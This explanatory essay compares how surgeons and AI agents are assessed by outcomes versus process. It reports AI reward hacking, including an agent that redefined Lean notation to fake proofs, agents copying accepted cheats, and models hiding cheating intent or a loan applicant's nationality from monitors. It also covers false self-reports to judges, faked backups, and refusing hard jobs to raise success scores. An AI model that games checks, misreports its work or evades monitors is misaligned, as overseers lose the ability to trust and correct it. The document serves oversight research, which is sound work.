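Developers can use fewer runs by concentrating on cases likely to go wrong. Kim and colleagues' method starts with ordinary tests, finds which inputs cause failures, and then tests those inputs more often. To keep the extra tests from inflating the estimated failure rate, it multiplies each failure by the input's share of normal use divided by its share of the tests. If a certain kind of database makes up 1% of real moves but 50% of the tests, each failure on it counts as 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.02 of a failure.

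In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing to reach the same precision. But it has to find some failures before it can look for more, and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem where they had seen too few failures.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the probability of a rare event in stages in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Suppose 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 20% of those produce an extremely long one. The probability of an extremely long answer is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, and a tester needs far fewer runs to estimate each stage than to estimate the final probability directly. The researchers used this method to estimate the probability of excessively long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 runs. However, a mathematical procedure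 generated the prompts, and the researchers warn against treating the probabilities as estimates for real use.

The method also needs a scale that measures how close a run came to a bad outcome. An agent either loses a database or doesn't, so a developer would have to measure something like how long the only copy of the data was at risk, which is already partly a judgement of how the agent worked.

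*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses a small test to measure how the chance of bad behaviour grows from the worst 1% of queries to the worst 0.1%, then extrapolates to predict the chance for the worst 0.001%. The forecasts can be sensitive to which queries are in the test.

Harrison and colleagues recommend studying rare events mainly at the level of the hospital, because no surgeon has enough cases. Agents have an advantage here, because a developer could combine the records of every company that uses the same agent. If 1,000 companies each reported 300 moves without a failure, the limit would fall from 1% to 0.001%, provided that the moves were independent and nobody hid a failure. The count would have to start again with each new model.

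### Right results reached the wrong way

Running an agent more times won't reveal a fault that the measured result leaves out. The news organisation ProPublica published complication rates for about 17,000 American surgeons. Ban, Cohen and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of the ProPublica surgeon scorecard "adjusted complication rate" measure specifications* that these rates counted only deaths in hospital and related readmissions within 30 days. A patient who spent two extra weeks in hospital with an infection and then recovered at home would have counted as a good result.

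Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested how much an assessor of agents can miss in this way. In a simulated support desk, the agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and check that the customer is eligible. It then has to refund exactly the authorised amount, or refer the case to someone else if the customer isn't eligible. The software doesn't stop the agent from skipping a check, and a real payment system might not either.

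A script produced correct runs, and a program then made one change to each of many copies, such as removing the eligibility check. Mohammadi therefore knew exactly which runs were faulty. Of 400 trajectories, 100 were clean, 175 had a fault but still ended with the right refund or referral, and 125 had a fault that made the ending wrong:

| Method of checking | Faulty runs flagged, right ending | Faulty runs flagged, wrong ending | Clean runs flagged |
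|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the ending with the correct one | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model judge that reads only the request and final reply | 45% | 84% | 33% |
| Same model, told to check every step | 77% | 98% | 0% |

The first row follows from how Mohammadi defined the two groups. The result in the second row looks better than it is, because the judge also flagged a third of the clean runs. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the one in the clean run, so this judge could not tell the two runs apart, but the judge that checked every step flagged all 200.

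That judge was much worse at checking the reply itself. The program added an invented promise to the agent's message in 50 runs, and the judge detected only nine of them. In one run, it accepted the agent's claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of real runs were faulty, nearly half of its alarms could be false.

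The size of the gap between results and process also depends on which faults Mohammadi chose to insert. When a small language model handled 60 requests itself, the automatic checks found 13 faulty runs, and comparing endings would have caught the 10 that ended wrongly. But the checks couldn't detect two of the six kinds of fault, both of which leave the ending correct.

Cao and colleagues studied runs in which models acted freely. In their retail tasks, requiring a successful agent to obey the rules and serve the customer properly changed the results a great deal:

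| Model | Tasks completed | Completed without a breach | Completed four times out of four | Four out of four without a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |

A company choosing by results alone would have preferred Mistral's model to Kimi, although Kimi completed more tasks without a breach. Cao and colleagues also read all 131 successful airline runs in which their judge had found a breach, and agreed with it about 94–95% of the time. This makes it less worrying that GPT-5 was both a judge and one of the models tested, but reading only these runs couldn't reveal breaches the judge had missed.

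The results were sometimes wrong. In a few runs, the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could carry out an action, and the benchmark counted the run as a success by accident. Judging the process is also incomplete, because Cao and colleagues could check only written rules and instructions, and an experienced airline employee might follow good practices that nobody has written down.

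### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests can miss much of what people want from code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed. Yet the conditions were fairly easy, since the human solutions to these problems changed only about 17 lines on average and METR told the maintainers not to reject a change for lacking tests of its own.

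A model's test score can rise without the model producing much more usable work. Claude Opus 4, for example, passed the automatic tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have accepted hardly any more of its changes. On many problems where the earlier model's code had failed the tests, Opus 4's code passed but was of poor quality. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly improved code quality.

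It is less clear whether test scores are becoming more misleading over time. Across the five models, the share of changes that maintainers would accept rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests (standard error 5.5). When METR left out GPT-5, which had not been the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1).

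The maintainers were objecting to the finished code, which is itself a result. Some of the harm from untidy code comes later, when another programmer has to change it. A company could measure that harm by recording how long later changes take, much as Codman followed his patients for years, but it would have to wait until those changes were made.

### Can the result include the harm?

Supporters of outcome-based oversight can reply that all these examples used poor measures of the result. If customers care about being told the truth, a false statement is a bad result, and the test should count it.

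Judging an agent by its results works when the harm leaves evidence that someone can check in time. In the airline runs that Cao and colleagues read, false statements about policies or data made up 35% of GPT-5's breaches, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's. A better test could catch many of these breaches by comparing what the agent told the customer with the written policy and the database, without scoring the agent's other steps.

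Unsafe work is much harder to detect from results when the harm is rare. Suppose an agent skips the backup in one of every five database moves, and a disk fails in one of every 2,000. The agent will lose a customer's data about once in 10,000 moves (1/5 × 1/2,000). Even if a company counts data loss when it measures results, it would need about 30,000 moves for a 95% chance of seeing one. An engineer who reads trajectories would need only 14 for the same chance of finding a missing backup, because the chance that all 14 include a backup is about 4% (0.8^14 ≈ 0.04).

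Rehearsals with deliberate disk failures would narrow this gap. If developers made a disk fail in half of the rehearsals, the agent would lose data in about one rehearsal in ten, and 29 rehearsals would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss. But developers can rehearse only the failures they have thought of and can reproduce.

Reading trajectories requires far fewer runs than counting disasters only because careless steps are more common. If the old server kept a complete copy of the data, the engineer would find many missing backups, but none of them would put the data at risk.

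## What happens when people or agents work to the score?

An engineer who reads 14 trajectories will probably notice if the agent didn't make a backup, unless the agent has learned to make it look as if it did. Most of the surgical studies described so far rated surgeons who had little to gain from a high score. When a career or a reward in training depends on the score, people and agents change what they do in order to raise it, and the changes they make depend on the kind of score.

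### Heart surgeons and their report cards

In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's risk-adjusted death rate for heart bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing rates for both hospitals and surgeons in November of that year. A surgeon with a high rate can lower it by operating better or by turning away patients who are likely to die.

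Risk adjustment is meant to remove the reason for turning patients away, but it can't account for everything a surgeon learns by examining a patient. For example, two patients may both have diabetes on their records even though one is much sicker. Even a fair adjustment may not reassure a cautious surgeon, because a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation that a few lucky survivals would barely improve.

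Many surgeons admit that report cards influence which patients they operate on. In a 1996 survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of report cards. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites another survey in which 66% of New York heart surgeons were less likely to do a high-risk bypass than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta, which the state did not report. It also describes concerns that surgeons give trainees fewer complex cases.

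In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in the records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They also followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated, so patients whom surgeons turned away stayed in the study.

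The researchers judged how ill patients were by their hospital care in the previous year. In the table, "sicker" patients are those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack. The ranges reflect two assumptions about when New York's report cards took effect:

| Measure | Change linked to report cards |
|---|---|
| Bypass patients' hospital spending in the year before surgery | 3.9–5.3% lower |
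| Heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year | 0.6–0.9 percentage points higher |
| Sicker heart attack patients who had an artery opened with a balloon within a year | 1.5–1.7 points lower |
| Bypass patients who died within a year | 1.0–1.2 points lower |
| Sicker heart attack patients who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year | About 2 points higher |

The extra bypasses all went to healthier patients, and the sicker heart attack patients did worse. Anyone who looked only at deaths after bypass surgery would still have concluded that care had improved.

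The size of the harm is hard to explain. Sicker patients had about as many bypasses as before, or about one percentage point fewer when Dranove and colleagues compared the two states only with three nearby ones. Fewer than two in 100 missed out on a balloon procedure, yet about two in 100 more returned to hospital with heart failure. The researchers suggest that delays and other unobserved changes in care caused some of the harm. Because only two states published report cards, something else that happened there could also be partly responsible, though the main results held when the researchers allowed for existing trends in those states.

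The report cards also seem to have done some good, because teaching hospitals began to treat more of the sickest patients. The study covers only the first few years, before many surgeons could have retrained or given up the operation.

### Studies that found no avoidance

Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, found that the share of elderly New Yorkers who went to other states for a bypass fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. That share should have risen if New York's surgeons were turning patients away. Elderly heart attack patients in New York also became more likely to have a bypass. Deaths within 30 days of the operation fell by 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationwide.

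Much of this is compatible with the later study, which also found more bypasses overall and fewer deaths among bypass patients. The two studies differ on whether those patients were becoming sicker or healthier. Peterson and colleagues' data end in 1992, when the figures for individual surgeons were new.

The best evidence against avoidance comes from England's publication of bowel cancer surgeons' death rates in 2013. Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes*, studied 111,431 patients with a new diagnosis, including those who never had an operation:

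| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had major surgery | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| Major operations recorded as urgent or emergency | 15.5% | 15.6% |
| Predicted deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Actual deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Actual deaths within 90 days of urgent or emergency surgery | 15.3% | 15.6% |

The second row matters because the published rates covered only planned operations, so a surgeon could have hidden a risky case by calling it urgent. Surgeons could also have raised the number of expected deaths by exaggerating how ill their patients were, but the recorded fitness grades hardly changed.

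The share of planned operations on patients whose cancer had spread did fall, from 9.6% to 7.2%, as it would if surgeons were avoiding these patients. But the fall may not be real, because in 2013 the national audit changed how it recorded the spread of cancer, and the share of patients with this information missing rose from about 3% to 11%.

Surgeons may also avoid risk less than they believe. Rankin and colleagues cite a British survey in which 86.6% of heart surgeons believed that monitoring individual death rates had made surgeons avoid risk. But another British study found that surgeons did more operations on swollen abdominal arteries after publication began, with no significant change in how ill the patients were.

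One possible reason that surgeons would avoid patients in New York but not in England is that the English figures were a threat to very few of them. Most bowel cancer surgeons do too few operations for a death rate to show that one of them is performing poorly. Heart surgeons do more, so their death rates are better evidence of how well they perform. If this explanation is right, a score that is better at identifying poor performers also gives them more reason to manipulate it. Another possible reason is that heart patients often have alternatives to surgery, which makes it easier for surgeons to turn them away.

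Whoever designs the score can reduce the temptation to avoid risky patients. Leivaditis and colleagues report that surgeons avoided fewer of these patients after some authorities stopped including heart attack patients in shock in the score. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness, instead of only those who had an operation.

Developers could do the same for agents by counting the jobs an agent refuses. Suppose an agent is given 80 easy database moves and 20 hard ones, and would complete 98% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. If it accepts them all, its success rate is 92.4%. If it refuses the hard ones, its rate rises to 98%, but it moves about 78 databases instead of 92. Sometimes refusing is right, so an overseer would have to read a sample of refusals as well as count them.

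### Generous ratings

Ratings have a different weakness, which is that the people who give them may have reasons to be generous. American training programmes rate their own residents on the Milestones scales. A low rating can lead to extra teaching, an awkward conversation and perhaps an appeal, and high ratings make the programme look good.

Inflated ratings would explain why Smith and colleagues found a link between ratings and complications only in programmes with low average ratings. But a high average could also mean that a programme has good residents.

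Inflation does most harm near the top of the scale, where ratings crowd together because a resident who deserves a 5 can't get 5.5. Lower on the scale, a programme can add half a point to everyone's rating without changing the order of its residents. Suppose residents' deserved ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. Reliability, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between residents, is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.80. If inflation halves the real differences and the noise stays the same, reliability falls to 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.0625) = 0.50.

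A company that sells an agent and also grades it has a similar interest in grading it generously. The agent can influence its assessor too. In Lù and colleagues' tests, a model judge accepted an agent's false report that it had applied a search filter. Training that rewarded the judge's approval would presumably produce more false reports like that.

### Passing the test without doing the work

Judging agents by results encourages the simplest kind of reward hacking, in which an agent gets the test to accept work it hasn't done. Even a mathematical proof checker doesn't prevent this. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on problems in Lean, a proof assistant whose kernel checks every step.

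One agent, called prover-theta, noticed that the grader blocked only four Lean commands, not including the one for defining local notation. An agent could therefore change what a theorem's symbols meant without changing its text, much as someone could "prove" that 2 + 2 = 5 by redefining the equals sign. The unproved conjecture became a trivially true statement, and the grader accepted it. Prover-theta recorded the trick in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

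The kernel presumably worked correctly. The fault was in the surrounding software, which was supposed to ensure that the agents proved the right theorem. A mathematician therefore has to check, after the agents finish as well as before they start, that the theorem's statement means what it should.

The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents that looked there for good technique found fraudulent proofs instead.

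### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on what makes agents copy a cheat. Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

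An honest agent could submit correct code or report the faulty test. A cheating agent might write code that solved the problem properly except for one input, for which it returned the wrong answer that the test expected. Some agents could also see a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. These results come from several of the experiments, all using the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

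| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and a teammate's warning | 20% |

Agents cheated more when they had reason to expect that cheating would be accepted. Those shown an accepted cheat often cited the acceptance in their reasoning as grounds for copying it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. Even with an empty record, and so no example to copy, 30 out of 68 agents cheated when they learned that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 out of 68 without that information.

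Many agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected, so approval doesn't fully explain the copying. A cheat also shows how to pass a test that honest code can't. The method stays in the record even after the reviewer rejects the cheat, and Vaid suggests testing whether deleting it would help.

The cheating carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%).

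Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the second problem in these networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

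The rates are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because no honest agent could pass all the tests in the experiments, while most real tests can be passed honestly. The experiments are better evidence of how an overseer's approval affects agents. If a developer lets an automatic test mark work as accepted in a record that other agents read, those agents may learn the test's loopholes. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before marking any work as accepted.

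Some evidence of the same thing comes from outside experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test used a message board to share ways to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have encouraged bad behaviour more than it caused it.

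### Steps that merely look good

Scoring each step makes it harder for an agent to get full marks with a single trick at the end, but it gives the agent more scores to manipulate. A process reward model gives high marks to steps that resemble the good ones in its training. An agent could run a command called "backup" that copies an empty folder, or write "I have checked that the copy is complete" without checking. If the reward model gives these steps the same mark as real ones, training won't favor the real ones, which take longer. DeepSeek cited this kind of exploitation as one reason it didn't rely on process reward models.

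How a developer combines the step scores also affects what the agent learns. Suppose an agent takes ten useful steps, each scoring 0.95. It could add ten pointless checks, each scoring 0.90, or leave out two of its steps, the backup and the test of the backup:

| Rule | Ten useful steps | With ten pointless checks | Without the backup and its test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.5 | 18.5 | 7.6 |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
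| Lowest | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.95 |

Adding up the step scores rewards an agent for padding its work with extra steps, and multiplying them rewards it for skipping the backup. The other two rules don't reward it for making a backup. This assumes that the reward model scores only the steps it is given and doesn't account for missing ones, so an overseer also needs a list of essential steps.

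Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) showed in *MONA* a model learning steps that only looked good. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash programming problems to solve in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests, which another model scored for validity and correctness. It then wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed.

The model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set in which every test had the same right answer, and then to write programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its rewards rose during training, but its programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. Each test could get full marks because the scorer didn't check whether the tests covered the whole problem.

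### Penalising bad intentions

An agent that writes out its reasoning may reveal that it plans to cheat, so a developer might try penalising such plans. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), whose result Vaid summarises, tested this. A monitor that read a model's reasoning could detect cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the model heavily on it, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention in its reasoning.

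The penalty applied to what the model wrote, so the model could avoid it by writing something else. Vaid also cites a 2026 study in which models learned to hide their cheating when training penalised only their final actions, so leaving the reasoning unpenalised may not keep it honest either.

Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. In one of their experiments, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always matched the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time.

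The trained model almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in its tone, for instance by describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's decisions got much worse.

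The experiment shows that a monitor can miss hidden information, but it is weaker evidence than Baker and colleagues' work that penalties cause the hiding. The researchers once reversed the penalty by mistake, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality.

### Rewarding a forecast instead of the result

In both experiments, the reward for the first step depended partly on what happened in the second. Easy tests raised the reward because the program then passed them. Farquhar and colleagues propose breaking this link with a method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). The training is "myopic", or short-sighted, because later rewards don't count towards earlier actions. An overseer provides the non-myopic approval by judging how useful each action is likely to be for the rest of the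 task.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action *a* in situation *s* with the highest value of:

reward now(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now(s, a) + overseer's approval(s, a)

Training then works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The overseer forecasts how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next.
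3. Training adds this forecast to any immediate reward and makes the action more or less likely.
4. The agent carries on to the next step, and nothing that happens there changes the credit for the first.

The test-writing task shows the difference. Suppose thorough and easy tests both get 0.9 from the scorer, and the model expects its program to pass 60% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones:

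| First step | Score for the tests | Expected score for the program | Total in ordinary training | Total for this step under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Easy tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training pushes the model towards easy tests. MONA doesn't push the model towards easy or thorough tests, so nothing in the training leads it to abandon thorough ones, even though the scorer can't distinguish the two. In the experiment, models trained with MONA got lower rewards than those trained the ordinary way, but their programs did better on the separate tests. The researchers repeated the training ten times with each method.

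MONA would also help with the database agent's backup, which hardly ever raises a reward based on the result. An overseer using MONA would approve the backup as a sensible precaution when the agent made it. A good surgical supervisor judges a trainee's decision during an operation in much the same way, before anyone knows how the patient will do.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than one trained normally. They wanted this in the loan task, because the extra reward came from using nationality. But such an agent might also miss a brilliant plan whose first step looks wrong. When AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent. An overseer would probably have disapproved of that move, so it would have been hard to teach with MONA.

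An overseer's poor forecasts can make it harder to train an agent that does well without cheating. In a simple grid game, an agent had to push a block into a hole in view of a camera, and could cheat by blocking the camera and scoring twice. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the agent did well only if training counted rewards several steps ahead. Counting rewards further ahead also made the agent more likely to learn to block the camera.

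The overseer must not base the forecast on what actually happens. In one version of the loan task, the researchers replaced the forecast with a measure of how well a fixed copy of the model did when it finished the task. The agent soon went back to hiding nationality in its tone, since that helped the copy too.

MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. The model can still write a program that just returns the answers its tests expect, and the database agent can still back up an empty folder if that fools the overseer. The experiments with language models had only two steps, and in the test-writing task the researchers told the model to program badly so that it had room to improve. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised better monitoring first.

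### Why surgeons are a poor guide to training

The comparison with surgeons is weakest when it comes to the pressure a score creates. A surgeon may get a report card once a year, whereas an agent in training may receive millions of scores, and each batch changes the agent. So a loophole it rarely uses at first can become its normal way of working.

Suppose that an agent fakes its backup in one run out of 1,000, and that the assessor can't tell. Faking saves time and so earns slightly more reward, and each round of training raises the odds of it by 10%. The odds start at 1 to 999, and after *t* rounds they are:

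1.1^t / 999

| Rounds of training | Runs with a fake backup |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 73 | 51% |
| 145 | 99.9% |

Real training is less regular than this, but the example shows why a careful check beforehand may not help. A developer who examined 300 runs before training would have a 74% chance of seeing no fake backups (0.999^300), and would find that the assessor's scores matched the quality of the work almost perfectly. After 145 rounds of training, the agent would be faking backups in nearly every run, and the same assessor, unchanged, would be giving them good marks.

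The surgical evidence therefore can't show that ratings would still predict results if they were used to reward an agent. The Michigan surgeons could send their best video, but they couldn't practise against the rating form thousands of times, as an agent could in training. The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' Trajectory Quality Score, which they used only to choose runs for a single round of training. An agent rewarded by that score over many rounds could learn to switch between tools unnecessarily, because switching raises the score.

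Learning to cheat on a score may also change how an agent behaves elsewhere. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe work by Anthropic in which models that learned reward hacking on programming tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. By contrast, a heart surgeon who turns away a risky patient to protect a score probably doesn't become less honest about everything else.

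Developers have an advantage over hospitals because they can stop training to check the agent. They can compare the reward from the partly trained agent's runs with a measure that played no part in training, as Farquhar and colleagues did with their separate tests. If the reward keeps rising while the other measure falls, the agent is probably learning to exploit the score. The developers can then go back to an earlier version, whereas New York's health department could not return its surgeons to the way they worked in 1990.

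## Can the assessor follow a more capable performer?

To judge how someone worked, an assessor has to see the work and understand it. An engineer with the database agent's full trajectory can see every command, but may not realise that locking the old server protects the data. A surgeon who watches a colleague's video understands the operation, but the camera shows only part of what the colleague did. Seeing and understanding the work both become harder as agents become more capable.

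### What a surgical video leaves out

The camera in a keyhole operation records instruments and tissue, but not whether the patient needed the operation, which other treatments the surgeon considered, or what the surgeon said to the team. Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* that teamwork, communication and mental workload affect patients in ways this camera can't capture. The surgeon's written report doesn't supply the missing information, because the surgeon dictates it afterwards and tends to make the operation sound smoother than it was.

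In *Identifying novel indicators of non-technical skills derived from operative video annotation*, Dick, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked twelve specialists in assessing non-technical skills to rate surgeons' decision-making and awareness of the situation from silent video. The specialists had an average of 22.5 years of clinical experience. Three of them rated each of 40 five-minute segments, each taken from a different appendix removal. Reliability ranged from −0.48 in one group to 0.65 in another. A value of zero or below means that the raters agreed no better than chance.

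The researchers then looked for visible actions that could explain the average ratings. Five measures, including how often the surgeon used heat to seal tissue, accounted for about 40% of the variation. Ratings were higher for surgeons who dropped tissue more often. Dick and colleagues suggest that a surgeon's recovery from a slip may reveal more about their judgement than a run without slips. The link could also be a coincidence, since the researchers tried many measures on only 40 videos.

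A disastrous operation can also look skilful on video, because a surgeon may cut the wrong duct with perfect control of the instruments. Mascagni and colleagues describe an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries during gallbladder removal. In 97% of them, the main cause was a visual illusion in which the surgeon mistook the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct, while poor technique accounted for only 3%.

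To prevent this, surgeons should, under surgical guidelines, clear away enough tissue to identify the structures with certainty before cutting anything, a standard called the critical view of safety. Two video audits found that surgeons had achieved it in only 9% and 16% of operations. An assessor can see on video whether the surgeon achieved this view, but only if the assessor knows what it should look like.

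### Peers, crowds and surgeons themselves

In the Michigan study of gastric bypass, the assessors were fellow surgeons, and their ratings predicted early complications. But surgeons have little time to watch one another's videos. Crowdsourcing is a cheaper alternative in which many people, often with no medical training, rate a video online.

Studies conflict on whether crowds' ratings of surgical skill match experts'. According to *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill* (Wan, Peven and colleagues, 2024), early studies found that crowds' ratings correlated highly with experts' and differed from them only slightly, but a later study found a poor correlation and concluded that assessment still required experts.

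One possible explanation is that the studies gave crowds tasks of different difficulty. Most people can probably tell a beginner who fumbles with a needle from a surgeon who doesn't. They would find it much harder to rank two experienced surgeons, or to notice that a smooth cut was in the wrong layer of tissue. If 50 lay raters all mistake careful dissection for hesitation, averaging their ratings won't correct the error.

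Surgeons understand their own work better than any crowd does, and they know why they did it. But they don't always judge it well. Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness by Comparing Self vs Peer Ratings*, asked 25 Michigan surgeons to rate their own videos of sleeve gastrectomy, and had other surgeons rate the same videos. The self-ratings ranged from 2.5 to 5 out of 5. The researchers divided each surgeon's self-rating by the peers' rating and compared the six surgeons with the highest ratios with the six with the lowest:

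| | Surgeons who most overrated themselves | Surgeons with the lowest self-ratings relative to peers' |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating divided by peers' rating | 1.58 | 0.94 |
| Average rating from peers | 2.98 | 3.79 |
| Leaks after gastric bypass | 0.65% | 0.27% |

The two groups had similar experience and similar complication rates after sleeve gastrectomy, the operation in the videos. The difference in leaks appeared only after gastric bypass, which is more complex, and amounted to about four extra leaks per 1,000 operations.

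It isn't clear that poor self-awareness, rather than lower skill, caused the extra leaks. Dividing by the peers' rating tends to put surgeons with low peer ratings in the first group. Even if everyone had given themselves a 4, the surgeons their peers rated lowest would have had the highest ratios. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare surgeons with the same peer rating but different self-ratings.

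Agents can be unreliable about their own work too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports on cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). All five models cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI's use of "cheating" does not necessarily mean that a model intended to deceive anyone. An overseer who relied on the models' own answers would have missed most of the cheating.

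### Automatic ratings of surgery

Software could review far more operations than surgeons can. *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos* (Kiyasseh, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes SAIS, a system that analyses videos of robotic surgery. It identifies the surgical step and the surgeon's gestures, and assesses how skilfully the surgeon handles and drives the needle.

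The researchers trained SAIS only on videos from the University of Southern California, then tested it there and at two other hospitals. The table shows how accurately it recognised skill, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Hospital | Handling the needle | Driving the needle |
|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California | 0.849 | 0.821 |
| St. Antonius Hospital, Germany | 0.880 | 0.821 |
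| Houston Methodist Hospital | 0.804 | 0.719 |

SAIS worked well on surgeons who were new to it, but less well on a new kind of operation. When the researchers moved it from prostate to kidney surgery, its accuracy at recognising one gesture, hooking tissue, fell from 0.768 to 0.615. They suggest this happened because surgeons were hooking a different kind of tissue.

Kiyasseh and colleagues hope that such systems will help researchers learn how surgeons' actions affect patients' recovery. There is some reason to expect a link, because Dick and colleagues cite earlier work that associated surgeons' gestures with how well patients' bodies worked after surgery. But a system could recognise a gesture correctly without being able to determine whether it was the right one for that patient.

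Other systems try to reproduce the scores on the OSATS form. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SurgSkill-Bench*, collected 214 clips of simulated surgery, each about a minute long, with scores and written comments from at least two experts. They tested several video models, both with and without the comments. One of them, ViViT, distinguished higher-scoring clips from lower-scoring ones with this accuracy:

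| Frames the model saw | Video alone | Video and experts' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Chosen because the picture had changed | 0.85 | 0.88 |

With evenly spaced frames, the model did barely better than guessing until it read the experts' comments. The same experts had given the scores, and a comment such as "clumsy with the needle" reveals much of the score, so the model's assessment wasn't independent.

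The higher accuracy from selected frames looks more promising, but the researchers divided the data by clip, not by trainee. If one trainee made several clips, the model could have learned to recognise that trainee's gloves or workbench and repeated that trainee's scores from the training data. Dang and colleagues had incomplete records of who made which clip, so they couldn't rule this out.

Wan and colleagues found a related problem in cataract surgery. When they let a network select which part of the picture to focus on, it sometimes focused on an empty corner. Training it to focus on the tips of the instruments made it better at telling experts from novices in a new set of videos. A rating can therefore match an expert's for reasons that have little to do with skill, and fail when the setting changes.

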